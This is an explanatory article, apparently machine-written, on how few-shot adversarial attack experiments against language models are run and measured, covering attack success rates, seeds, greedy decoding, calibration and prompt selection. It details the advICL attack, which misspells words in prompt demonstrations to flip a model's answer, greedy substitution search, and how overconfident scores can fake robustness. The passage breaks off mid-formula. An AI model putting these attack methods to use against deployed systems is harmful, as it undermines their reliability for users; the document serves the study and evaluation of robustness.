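# How few-shot attack experiments on language models are run: data splits, random seeds and greedy decoding

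## What a few-shot attack experiment measures

Few-shot learning adapts a language model to a task with a handful of labelled examples. A few-shot attack experiment measures how often the model gives a wrong answer after an attacker alters the examples or the input within stated limits. The result depends on the model and the attack, but also on which inputs the experimenters test, which examples the model receives, and how they turn the model's probabilities into an answer. Most published experiments use small development and test splits, average results over several random seeds, and count the model's most probable answer as its answer.

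### Two forms of few-shot learning

Before 2020 the usual way to fit a language model to a task was fine-tuning, that is, further training on labelled examples, which changes the model's weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, put the usual requirement at thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples for every new task. With GPT-3, a model of 175 billion parameters, they tried something cheaper. They placed the labelled examples in the prompt, typically 10 to 100 of them, and let the model continue the text without any change to its weights. Such an example is a demonstration, and the input that follows the demonstrations is the query. Here is a sentiment-classification prompt in the template of Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, with made-up reviews:

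```
Choose sentiment from Positive or Negative.

Review: A warm and funny film from start to finish.
Sentiment: Positive

Review: Two hours I will never get back.
Sentiment: Negative

Review: The acting is fine but the plot goes nowhere.
Sentiment:
```

The model gives "Positive" and "Negative" each a score as the next word, and the label with the higher score is the prediction.

The other form is brief fine-tuning on very little data. Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, trained RoBERTa-large, a much smaller model that fills in blanks, on 16 examples per class. For film reviews, their template adds "It was ___." to the review, and the model learns to prefer "great" for a positive review and "terrible" for a negative one. With 32 reviews in all, this reached 92.7% accuracy, compared with 81.4% for ordinary fine-tuning, which has to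 train a new classification layer from scratch. An attacker has to tamper with the training examples before training, because they affect the model only through its weights, whereas demonstrations are in the prompt every time the model is used.

### What the attacker may alter and see

A threat model specifies what the attacker can change and what the attacker knows. The oldest target is the query, in which the attacker swaps a word for a synonym or misspells it ("foolish" becomes "fo01ish") without changing how a human reader understands the sentence. An attacker can instead alter only the demonstrations, as in the advICL attack (Wang and colleagues, 2023). A third option is to add the same phrase to every query. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of attacked test inputs, includes a case where the phrase is "and true is true" repeated five times. An alteration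 designed to work on many queries, including unseen ones, is called a universal attack.

Attack experiments differ in how much they assume the attacker knows about the model. At most, the attacker has the model's gradients, which show how its error would respond to a small change in each part of the input. Only someone who holds the weights can compute them. Under a narrower assumption the attacker sees scores, such as the probability of each label, and under the narrowest only the model's answer. Some attackers don't use the target model. They build the attack on a surrogate model and hope that it also works on the target. Most of the automatic attacks in *Adversarial GLUE* were built this way. *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding* (Nookala, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) tests few-shot models on that benchmark and lists as a limitation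 that the examples were not fitted to the models under test. A model that withstands ready-made examples may still be fooled by an attacker who can see its scores.

The threat model leaves parts of the attack unspecified. *TextAttack* (2020), a software framework that advICL builds on, divides an attack into a goal (usually a wrong label), a set of constraints on which changes are allowed, a transformation that proposes changes, and a search method that chooses among them. Changing any of these four parts can change the measured success.

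### Two accuracies and a success rate

Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the queries and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ their correct labels. Write $f(x_i)$ for the model's prediction and $f(A(x_i))$ for its prediction under attack, whether the attack touches the query or the demonstrations ahead of it. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{clean accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\mathbb{1}[f(x_i)=y_i],\qquad \text{attacked accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\mathbb{1}[f(A(x_i))=y_i],$$

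$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\sum_{i}\mathbb{1}[f(x_i)=y_i \text{ and } f(A(x_i))\neq y_i]}{\sum_{i}\mathbb{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]}.$$

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of originally correct answers that the attack turns wrong. Wang and colleagues (2021) write it as a sum of ratios, one per query, but that formula divides by zero for any query the model originally got wrong. They presumably meant the number of correct answers the attack turns wrong divided by the number of originally correct answers.

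Ten imaginary queries show how the measures behave.

| Query | Correct label | Answer without attack | Answer under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| 2 | Positive | Positive | Negative |
| 3 | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| 4 | Negative | Negative | Positive |
| 5 | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| 6 | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| 7 | Positive | Negative | Positive |
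| 8 | Negative | Negative | Positive |
| 9 | Negative | Positive | Positive |
| 10 | Positive | Positive | Positive |

Without the attack, the model gets eight right (all but 7 and 9), so clean accuracy is 80%. Under attack, it gets six right, so attacked accuracy is 60%. The attack turns three of the eight originally right answers wrong (2, 4 and 8), so the ASR is 3/8, or 37.5%.

On query 7, the attack accidentally pushed the model into the correct answer, which raises attacked accuracy but doesn't change the ASR. The relative drop in accuracy, (80 − 60)/80 = 25%, therefore differs from the ASR. The two agree only if the attack corrects no wrong answers, as when experimenters attack only the queries that the model got right and count the rest as errors. Nookala and colleagues report the relative drop, but compute it between two different sets of inputs. Wang and colleagues (2023) use the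 same fraction when they try altered demonstrations on unseen queries. For demonstrations altered to mislead the model on one particular query, the fraction is sometimes negative, which an ASR cannot be. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, divide successes by the total number of attacks. On the toy set this gives 3/10 if the total includes attacks on queries that the model had already got wrong, and 3/8 if it doesn't.

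If the model writes free text, there may be no label to compare its output with. The attack success rate (ASR) is then the share of requests for which a human or automatic judge finds the attack successful.

### Small splits and the binomial standard error

Experimenters use a development split of labelled data to choose prompts, settings or attacks, and use a test split only once, for the reported result. They deliberately keep the development split small. Gao and colleagues make theirs exactly as large as the training set, arguing that a larger one gives a considerable advantage and defeats the purpose of learning from little data. An experimenter with 500 labelled examples for tuning the prompt, for instance, no longer faces the shortage of data that few-shot learning was meant for.

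The test split is small mostly because attacks take a lot of computation. Established datasets often have labelled test inputs to spare, but attacking each one takes many model calls (single runs of the model). Yoo and colleagues counted the calls for attacks on BERT, a small model by present standards. The averages ranged from 7 calls per input, for a simple search on short sentence pairs, to 62,346, for an elaborate search on long reviews. One attack between these extremes averaged 3,668 calls per review, so attacking 1,000 reviews took about 3.7 million calls for a single entry in a results table. Small test sets are still used with newer models. For example, *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) evaluates every attack on 100 samples.

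What does such a saving cost in precision? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test questions as a random selection from a much larger imaginary pool. If a proportion $p$ of $n$ independent questions comes out one way, the standard error of that proportion is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. The error is largest at $p=0.5$.

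| Queries (n) | Standard error at p = 0.5 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | ± 13.9 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | ± 9.8 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | ± 4.4 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | ± 3.1 points |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many queries. For the ASR, $n$ is the number of queries the model answered correctly before the attack. With 100 queries and a clean accuracy of 60%, only 60 count, and the standard error at $p=0.5$ grows from 5.0 to 6.5 percentage points.

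The formula is less reliable on small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated test sets with known true accuracies and found that nominal 95% intervals at $n=100$ contained the truth only 92.5% of the time. The formula does worse near 0% and 100%, where attack results often lie. If none of 100 attacks succeeds, it gives a standard error of zero, as if the defence were certain to hold. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a standard correction for proportions. The Wilson interval for zero successes in 100 runs from 0 to 3.7%. For the toy example's three successes in only eight queries, it runs from 14% to 69%.

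### Several seeds

The binomial formula accounts only for the choice of test inputs. Few-shot results also depend on which labelled examples the model received, and a larger test split does not remove that dependence. Gao and colleagues warn that results "may change dramatically given a new split of data", and average over five random selections of training and development examples. The 81.4% for ordinary fine-tuning has a standard deviation of 3.8 points across individual runs, so the standard error of the five-run average is 3.8/√5, or about 1.7 points.

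A seed is a number that fixes a random choice, so "five seeds" is informative only if the reader knows which choice they fix. It may be the selection of demonstrations (one such selection is a draw), their order, the training, or the attacker's search. *MixAT* (2025), a paper on training models to resist attacks, tests two of these separately. One test generates new attacks with three seeds against fixed models, and another repeats the training with different seeds. In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026), the seed fixes the training of a detector and, in one variant, also the random starting point of the perturbations used in training. An average over seeds in that variant does not show how much of the spread comes from each.

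### A fixed answer rule, and three meanings of "greedy"

A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens. Software can pick among them at random, so the same prompt may yield a different answer on the next call. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, removes that source of variation, but some randomness can remain. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that in one of its benchmarks this remaining randomness is at most 1 to 3% of the attack success rate (ASR).

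The rule can also change what is measured. Miller imagines true/false questions on which a model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and one. The model scores two thirds on average if it samples its answers and three quarters if it always gives the likelier one. He therefore advises against lowering the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, just to reduce noise. In practice the shift may be small. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for attacks through poisoned training data, found a mean ASR of 38.4% when models chose the most probable token at every step and 38.9% when they sampled randomly.

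Papers use "greedy" for two versions of this rule and for something unrelated. Greedy class selection, used for the sentiment prompt above, compares the scores of a fixed set of labels and predicts the class with the highest score. The model generates no text, so its answer is always one of the labels. Greedy decoding generates text by taking the most probable token (a word or piece of a word) at every step, and experimenters usually request it by setting the temperature to 0. With greedy decoding, the model may well answer the same prompt with a word that is neither label.

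Greedy search, by contrast, is how the attacker chooses which words to change. A ten-word sentence with five possible substitutes for each word has 6<sup>10</sup> − 1 altered versions, about 60 million, which is far too many to try. In the basic form that Yoo and colleagues describe, the attacker tries every permitted single change, keeps the one that most lowers the score of the correct label, and repeats until the model's answer changes or no permitted changes remain. The search can miss a combination that would have worked, so its ASR is a lower bound on what is achievable under the same constraints. advICL uses both greedy search by the attacker and greedy class selection by the model, but neither requires the other.

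### Reliability and comparability

A result is reliable if repeating the experiment with new random choices would give nearly the same result. Rerunning the code with the same seed doesn't test this, because it repeats the same choices. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025), which studies attacks that disturb a model's internal activations, repeated one measurement with three seeds and obtained success rates of 0.42, 0.56 and 0.65. The paper describes this variation as not substantial, which seems generous for a range of 23 percentage points. Its main results use only one seed, the one that gave 0.42 here. Results on commercial models may also fail to repeat because the provider has changed the model. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that one attack's success rate on GPT models fell to about 5% after its prompts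 became public, probably because of safety patches.

Two success rates can both be reliable and still not be comparable, because they may measure different things. In 2020, Yoo and colleagues criticized the "incomparable and unclear results" in the literature on text attacks, where researchers would change the search method and the permitted changes together and credit the search with the gain. In their own experiments, the same greedy search against the same model on the same kind of reviews succeeded in 39.5%, 63.2% or 93.2% of cases, depending on where the substitute words came from and which similarity checks they had to pass. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* leaves out attacks that rewrite the whole input for a similar reason, since its other attacks are only allowed to append a few tokens.

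Experimenters also differ in which successes they accept. In *Adversarial GLUE*, a synonym attack on film reviews had an ASR of 95.4% before filtering. After filters for transfer to other models, extent of changes and agreement among human readers, 9.0% remained. Wang and colleagues (2021) describe about 90% of automatically generated examples as invalid or ambiguous. By their own breakdown, however, the automatic filters removed most of the discarded examples, and these filters also discard examples just for failing to fool a second model.

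## Attacking the examples in the prompt: advICL and the choice of the most probable class

The advICL attack alters only the demonstrations in the prompt. Its name comes from in-context learning, the usual term for few-shot learning from a prompt. Wang and colleagues (2023) tested it on three small, now dated models: GPT2-XL, LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B, which is LLaMA-7B further trained on text from ChatGPT and GPT-4. The four tasks were judging the sentiment of a film review (SST-2, two classes), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (RTE, two classes), naming the type of answer a question requires (TREC, six classes) and naming the topic of an encyclopedia article (DBpedia, fourteen classes).

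### From label words to a prediction

Wang and colleagues use greedy class selection. Each class $c_k$ has a label word $\mathcal{V}(c_k)$, such as "Positive", and the experimenters read off the score that the model gives this word as the next token. Let $C$ be the instruction and the demonstrations, and $s(x,\_)$ the query in the same template with the label left blank. The prediction is

$$\hat y=\underset{c_k\in Y}{\arg\max}\; f\big(\mathcal{V}(c_k)\mid C,\,s(x,\_)\big),$$

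where $Y$ is the set of classes and arg max picks the one with the highest score. The scores are logits, raw numbers that a function called softmax turns into probabilities. Softmax keeps their order, so the same class wins either way. Some papers call this rule "greedy decoding", among them *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026).

In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the query is an article about the English footballer David Brightwell. LLaMA-7B originally gave "Athlete" a probability of 89%. After advICL misspelled words in the demonstrations (for instance, "Rievr" for "River"), "Artist" became the most probable class at 48%, since the top label among fourteen classes doesn't need a majority.

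### How the attack uses the same scores

The attacker knows the query and its correct label and sees the logits of the next token. The search has three steps:

1. Delete each word of the demonstrations in turn and record how far the score of the correct label falls. This ranks the words by importance.
2. Go down the ranking. For each word, try inserting a character, deleting one, swapping two, or replacing the whole word, and keep the change that lowers the correct label's score the most.
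3. Stop when the predicted class changes or the words run out.

The attack leaves the instruction and the demonstrations' labels unchanged. Each attempted change is informative only because the attack has access to a score. With only the predicted class, most changes would appear equally useless until one worked.

A limit keeps the altered demonstrations close to the originals. A separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, turns each sentence into a vector $\mathbf{e}(x)$, and the attack compares the original $x_i$ with the altered $x_i'$ by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

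$$\text{CosSim}(x_i,x_i')=\frac{\mathbf{e}(x_i)\cdot\mathbf{e}(x_i')}{\lVert\mathbf{e}(x_i)\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{e}(x_i')\rVert}\ge 0.8.$$

The appendix calls the measure "angular" instead. Angular similarity is usually 1 − θ/π for an angle θ. A limit of 0.8 on that scale means a cosine of at least 0.81, so the discrepancy hardly matters.

The limit applies to each demonstration separately. With one limit for the whole prompt, the attack could heavily alter a single demonstration, because the unchanged text around it would keep the overall similarity high. Wang and colleagues compared the two versions on SST-2 with LLaMA-7B. Human annotators accepted 65 to 74% of the altered prompts as coherent, grammatical and fluent under the overall limit, and 88 to 90% under the separate limits.

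Another inconsistency could affect the result more. In the main text, the search chooses only among changes that stay within the limit, but in the pseudocode, the whole attack fails as soon as a chosen change breaks it. The pseudocode version would give a lower ASR, and it is unclear from the paper which version produced the published numbers.

### Results with 1, 4 and 8 demonstrations

For each test input, Wang and colleagues selected demonstrations at random from the training data, and they repeated the process five times. Their wording leaves open whether all queries in a run shared one draw or each query had its own. If each had its own, every run already averages over many draws, and the five runs would agree more closely than five fixed sets of demonstrations would. The paper gives only averages, with no spread. These are the results for LLaMA-7B, in percent:

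| Dataset | Demonstrations | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 1 | 71.0 | 28.8 | 59.39 |
| DBpedia | 4 | 78.4 | 6.8 | 91.33 |
| DBpedia | 8 | 77.8 | 1.8 | 97.72 |
| SST-2 | 1 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 41.90 |
| SST-2 | 4 | 81.8 | 45.8 | 44.01 |
| SST-2 | 8 | 92.2 | 40.2 | 56.42 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that more demonstrations make the model easier to attack. Accuracy under attack on DBpedia supports this, since it falls from 28.8% to almost zero as the number of demonstrations grows. On SST-2, it is practically the same with eight demonstrations as with one. The ASR on SST-2 still rises by 14.5 points, because the model gets more answers right before the attack when it has eight demonstrations.

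Adding demonstrations also gives the attack more text to alter, since each of the eight demonstrations has its own similarity limit. The rise in ASR may therefore come from a weakness of longer prompts or from a stronger attack. An experiment that altered only one of the eight demonstrations would help to separate the two explanations.

### The arithmetic behind the ASR

The paper does not state the size of its test set, but all 72 accuracies in its main table are multiples of 0.2%, which is one prediction in 500. The most likely set-up is therefore 100 queries in each of five runs.

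If the attack corrects no wrong answers, the ASR should equal the relative drop in accuracy. The two match to within 0.2 points in 33 of the 36 cells, and the other three cells are all for GPT2-XL on TREC. With one demonstration, for example, that model's accuracy falls from 20.0% to 14.8% under attack, which implies an ASR of (20.0 − 14.8)/20.0 = 26.0%, but the paper reports 25.16%.

The gap could arise from computing an ASR for each run and then averaging the five. Here are five made-up runs of 100 queries that fit all three published figures:

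| Run | Correct without attack | Turned wrong | ASR of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 18 | 4 | 22.2% |
| 3 | 20 | 7 | 35.0% |
| 4 | 22 | 5 | 22.7% |
| 5 | 24 | 8 | 33.3% |
| Total | 100 | 26 | 26.0% pooled, 25.16% averaged |

Write $n_r$ for the number of correct answers in run $r$ and $a_r$ for that run's ASR. The pooled figure weights each run by its correct answers, and the average gives every run the same weight:

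$$\text{pooled}=\frac{\sum_r n_r a_r}{\sum_r n_r},\qquad \text{averaged}=\frac{1}{R}\sum_r a_r,\qquad \text{pooled}-\text{averaged}=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(n_r,a_r)}{\bar n}.$$

Here $R$ is the number of runs, $\bar n$ is the mean of the $n_r$, and the covariance is the average product of the deviations of $n_r$ and $a_r$ from their means. The pooled ASR is higher than the average when runs with more correct answers tend to have a higher ASR. Both calculations are valid, but pooling weights every correct answer equally while averaging weights every run equally, so a paper should name the one it uses. Eleven cells of the table match the pooled figure to the second decimal, more than averaging would be likely to produce by chance, so the table may mix the two.

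A difference of 0.84 points is small compared with the uncertainty in this cell. An accuracy of 20.0% means 100 correct answers out of 500, or about 20 per run. The binomial standard error of an ASR of 26% on 100 answers is 4.4 points, and even this is too low if the five runs reuse the same queries. By comparison, LLaMA-7B on SST-2 with eight demonstrations has 461 correct answers and a standard error of 2.3 points.

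Low accuracy also makes it harder to compare different numbers of demonstrations. GPT2-XL's ASR on TREC rises from 25.16% with one demonstration to 76.12% with eight, far more than noise would explain. But these rates are computed over 100 and 157 correct answers respectively, possibly for different queries. Guessing evenly among six classes would give about 17% accuracy, so many of the 100 answers were probably correct by chance. Computing the ASR only on queries that the model answers correctly in all three settings (one, four and eight demonstrations) would avoid this problem.

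The clearest case is a second SST-2 template, which drops the instruction and the words "Review" and "Sentiment". With eight demonstrations, GPT2-XL has a clean accuracy of 49.8% and an ASR of 95.92%. The attack easily changes the model's answers, but the model's accuracy was already at chance level for two classes. With one demonstration, the same template raises LLaMA-7B's ASR from 41.90% to 80.98%. Wang and colleagues reasonably take these results as evidence that advICL works across templates, but the results also show that ASR depends on the template.

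### Why experimenters take the most probable class

Greedy class selection needs no program to extract the answer from generated text. Such programs introduce errors. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), a study of generated answers in news classification, reports that answers the program could not parse biased accuracy downward, and that this bias grew with the number of demonstrations. In an attack experiment, an unparsed answer might count as a success for the attacker.

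The rule also takes little compute. *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for classification without labelled examples, points out that one model call gives the scores of all the labels if each is a single token. This saves compute in an attack that makes thousands of calls. The rule involves no random sampling, so a second run on the same prompt gives the same class unless the scores of two labels are so close that a rounding difference in the hardware can swap their order.

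The scores contain more than the winner. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct label these probabilities on three queries:

| Query | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Greedy class selection gets queries 1 and 2 right without the attack and only query 1 right under it. Accuracy falls from 67% to 33%, and the ASR is 50%. If the model sampled its answers instead, its expected accuracy would be the average probability of the correct label, which is 60% without the attack and 48% under it. The experimenter can compute both from the same scores without sampling. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), a study of how to measure misgendering by language models, similarly derives how often sampled answers would disagree with probability-based scoring. In this example, a sampled answer would differ from the greedy one with probability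 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3 on the three queries.

Sampling can produce an apparent ASR even without an attack. If the model answers each unattacked query twice, the expected number of answers that are right the first time and wrong the second is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.54. Since 1.8 right answers are expected the first time, the apparent ASR is 30%. Greedy class selection reduces this background rate to practically zero.

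But choosing the most probable class discards the margins. Query 2 counts as a full success for the attack although the probability moved by only 0.15, while the 0.10 drop on Query 1 isn't counted at all. If most of a model's predictions are near 0.5, its ASR will be high even if the attack barely changes its scores.

### Bias towards some label words

Scores near the decision boundary matter more if the boundary is in the wrong place. In *Calibrate Before Use*, whose templates and set-up advICL follows, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that GPT-3 favoured some labels regardless of the query. They traced this to biases towards labels that are frequent among the demonstrations, labels near the end of the prompt, and words common in the pretraining text. With three positive film reviews followed by one negative one, a small version of GPT-3 (2.7 billion parameters) answered "Negative"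 nearly 90% of the time on a balanced test set. On DBpedia it chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist", though the two classes were equally frequent.

A biased model may still distinguish the classes. For one sentiment prompt, the model gave "Positive" a high probability on most reviews, so the usual threshold of 50% produced many false positives. A threshold of 68% would have classified 94% of the validation reviews correctly.

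Finding that threshold normally takes labelled data. Zhao and colleagues estimate the bias with a query that has no content, such as "N/A". Their remedy, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability $\hat p_k$ by the probability $\hat p_{\text{cf},k}$ that the same label gets for the content-free query:

$$\hat y=\underset{k}{\arg\max}\;\frac{\hat p_k}{\hat p_{\text{cf},k}}.$$

In their example, the model gives "Positive" a probability of 61.8% when the input is "N/A". If it then scores a review as 58% positive and 42% negative, greedy class selection answers "Positive". Calibration divides each score by the class's probability for "N/A", which gives 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for "Positive" and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for "Negative", so the answer becomes "Negative". With two classes, this raises the threshold for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%.

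With four demonstrations on SST-2, calibration raised the small model's average accuracy over five draws from 59.1% to 79.9% and reduced the standard deviation from 10.2 to 7.8 points. The full GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, gained less than a point because its accuracy was already 93.6%. On TREC, however, the small model's standard deviation grew from 11.5 to 13.2 points.

An attack that alters the demonstrations might push every query towards "Negative". Under greedy class selection, many positive reviews would then count as successful attacks, even though the model could still rank good reviews above bad ones. Recalibrating on the altered prompt might restore much of the lost accuracy. Wang and colleagues mention Zhao and colleagues' correction as related work, but they don't include it in their prediction rule or report a calibrated ASR, so it is unclear how much of advICL's success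 comes from such a shift.

The problem persists in newer models. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) gave six models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters demonstrations that all had the same label, and accuracy fell to 12% or less on four tasks. If two classes are equally common, four random demonstrations share a label in one draw out of eight, and a single demonstration always produces such a prompt. Liu argues that the model treats the labels it has seen as the complete list of possible answers. That cannot hold for every prompt, because LLaMA-7B reached 71.0% on DBpedia with one demonstration, whose class would match the query's only about one time in fourteen. The instruction in that prompt names all fourteen classes, which may explain the higher accuracy.

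### Labels of several tokens and answers outside the set

The formula above assumes that each label is one token. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Negative" into "Neg" and "ative", so Wang and colleagues put a space before the word to make it a single token. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of multiple-choice tests, lists some papers that join the space to the label, as Wang and colleagues do, and others that treat it as a separate token.

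If no such trick is available, the usual method is to multiply the probabilities of the label's tokens, or equivalently add their logarithms, as *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) does. Each extra token multiplies the score by a number no greater than 1, so long labels tend to score lower. The study also rescales the scores to sum to 1 to make labels of different lengths comparable, but dividing every score by the same total does not change their ranking.

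Averaging the logarithms can change the ranking. Suppose one label is a single token with probability 0.30, and another has three tokens with probabilities 0.25, 0.90 and 0.95. The product for the longer label is 0.21, so the short label ranks first. The average logarithm is −1.20 for the short label and −0.51 for the long one, so the long label ranks first under this rule. *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026) compares summing and averaging on biomedical texts and notes that only the sum corresponds to the model's actual probabilities for the label strings. Averaging is a popular rule of thumb, but an ASR computed with one rule may not hold under the other.

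A larger problem is that the model may not have been going to answer with a label. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this can happen. The model may start a sentence such as "I believe the answer is A", where the first token isn't a label, or one such as "A possible answer could be C", where the first token looks like a label but means something else. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, observes that reading the first generated token at temperature 0 gives the same answer as comparing label scores if the most probable token is a label. Otherwise the two methods can differ, and the label scores alone don't show when they do.

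*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and asked how many out of 100 readers would answer it correctly, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted answers. In one example, Qwen3-4B put almost all its probability on the letter "A", because it was about to answer the quoted question. The five permitted numbers had a combined probability of about five in a trillion, yet rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1 still produced a plausible-looking forecast. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, these forecasts separated correct from incorrect readers no better than chance. The forecasts improved when Guo and colleagues started the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about". They recommend checking the total probability of the permitted answers, which requires no labelled data. Contextual calibration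 cannot detect this failure, since it only redistributes probability among the labels.

In most settings the effect on accuracy is much smaller. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compared label scores with generated answers for models that judge which of two responses is better. Accuracy differed by less than one point in seven of ten conditions. The two methods differed more in how often a model reversed its verdict after the two responses swapped places. On 924 pairs where Qwen3 models would not have begun with a verdict, the reversal rate was 89.7% with label scoring and 47.5% with generated answers. When label scoring forced a choice on these pairs, the models almost always picked whichever response came first.

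This matters for attack experiments because an ASR also counts changes in the answer between two versions of a prompt. Similar accuracies under label scoring and generation therefore don't guarantee similar success rates. Villuri and colleagues studied judges rather than attacks, and could measure the effect in only one family of models. Demonstrations also show the model what an answer should look like, which probably makes answers outside the label set rarer. But advICL alters those demonstrations, and Wang and colleagues do not report how often a label was the most probable token before or after the attack.

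### Rescaled scores and apparent robustness

An attack that follows the scores can fail because the scores are uninformative, even if the model is as easy to fool as before. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, produced this effect deliberately. They divided a classifier's logits $l_c$ by a constant $T$, called the temperature, before turning them into probabilities:

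$$P(c\mid x;T)=\frac{\exp(l_c/T)}{\sum_i \exp(l_i/T)}.$$

Dividing the logits by a positive constant $T$ keeps their order, so the predicted class stays the same and only the confidence changes. Suppose the logits are 2 for the correct class and 0 for the other, and the attacker finds a word change that lowers the 2 to 1.5. At $T=1$ the probability of the correct class drops from 0.88 to 0.82, so the attacker keeps the change. At $T=0.05$ the correct class's logit drops from 40 to 30, but its probability equals 1 to twelve decimal places both before and after. A computer that stores about seven digits rounds both probabilities to exactly 1, so the attacker can't see that the change helped.

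Raina and colleagues tested this on DeBERTa, a model that classifies text but does not generate it, using film reviews and four standard attacks on the query. The table gives accuracy in percent. In the last column, the attacker chose a temperature that made the probabilities realistic on labelled validation data, used those probabilities to search for altered reviews, and then tried those reviews on the overconfident model.

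| Test | Original model | Overconfident model | Overconfident model, attacker recalibrates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.96 | 88.96 | 88.96 |
| PWWS (word changes) | 20.42 | 59.29 | 20.45 |
| TextFooler (word changes) | 17.82 | 54.35 | 17.82 |
| DeepWordBug (character changes) | 20.11 | 65.60 | 21.64 |
| BAE (word changes) | 31.39 | 37.71 | 31.39 |

Accuracy under attack roughly triples for three of the attacks, but almost all of the gain disappears when the attacker recalibrates. The BAE attack was much less affected even before recalibration, so the size of the illusory gain depends on the attack.

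Developers can create the same illusion by accident. One training method meant to make models robust raised accuracy under the PWWS attack to 61.07%, but recalibration cut this to 23.08%, less than three points above the untreated model. Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to a step that normalizes the gradients during training. They recommend recalibrating in every robustness evaluation. Simple recalibration was not enough for extremely underconfident models, so the researchers had to search for the temperature that made the attack most effective.

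This calibration differs from Zhao and colleagues' contextual calibration, which divides each label's probability by a different number and can change the prediction. A temperature applies equally to all labels, so it cannot change which one is most probable. An experimenter who sees identical clean accuracy before and after a defence therefore cannot rule out that the defence only rescaled the scores.

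advICL should be less exposed to the problem. It reads logits, and dividing all logits by the same constant does not change which alteration lowers the correct label's logit the most. An attacker who receives only rounded probabilities from a commercial service has no such protection. Raina and colleagues tested only classifiers of DeBERTa's kind and suggest extending the test to generative models, so the size of the effect in few-shot prompting remains unmeasured in their work.

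## Choosing prompts with few labelled examples: the development split

The same advICL attack on LLaMA-7B succeeded about twice as often with one prompt template as with another. Researchers must choose the template before the attack starts, usually by comparing candidates on a development split. The number of labelled examples in that split affects both the model under attack (the victim model) and how far readers can trust its reported accuracy.

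### The labels behind few-shot results

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, argued that earlier work had overstated how well language models learn from a few examples, because researchers had used many more labelled examples to choose the prompt. Brown and colleagues, for example, tried different phrasings and numbers of demonstrations to raise GPT-3's accuracy on held-out data. Published code showed that the developers of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, had tuned its prompts on ImageNet's training set of 1.28 million images, although CLIP supposedly classified ImageNet photographs without any labelled examples. The developers put the gain from this tuning at 5%.

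Perez and colleagues call this tuned few-shot learning. In true few-shot learning, the experimenter chooses everything, including the prompt, using only the few examples the model learns from. They argue that researchers should compare a tuned method with ordinary training on the training and development data combined, since anyone with the extra labels could train on them.

### Cross-validation and minimum description length

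Suppose an experimenter has five labelled examples and several candidate prompts. Cross-validation scores each prompt on the examples themselves:

1. Put four of the examples in the prompt as demonstrations and use the fifth as the query.
2. Record the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct answer. This loss is small if the model was confident and right, and large if it was confident and wrong.
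3. Repeat until each example has served as the query once, and average the five losses.
4. Choose the prompt with the lowest average.

Minimum description length uses the examples in sequence. The model predicts the first label with no demonstrations, the second with one, and so on up to the fifth with four. The experimenter again averages the losses and chooses the prompt with the lowest average. The name comes from data compression, where a label to which the model assigns probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to store. The chosen prompt is therefore the one that gives the shortest description of the labels.

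For a prompt $P$ and examples $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_N,y_N)$, the two rules are

$$\text{CV}(P)=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p\big(y_i\mid x_i,P,\text{all other examples}\big),$$

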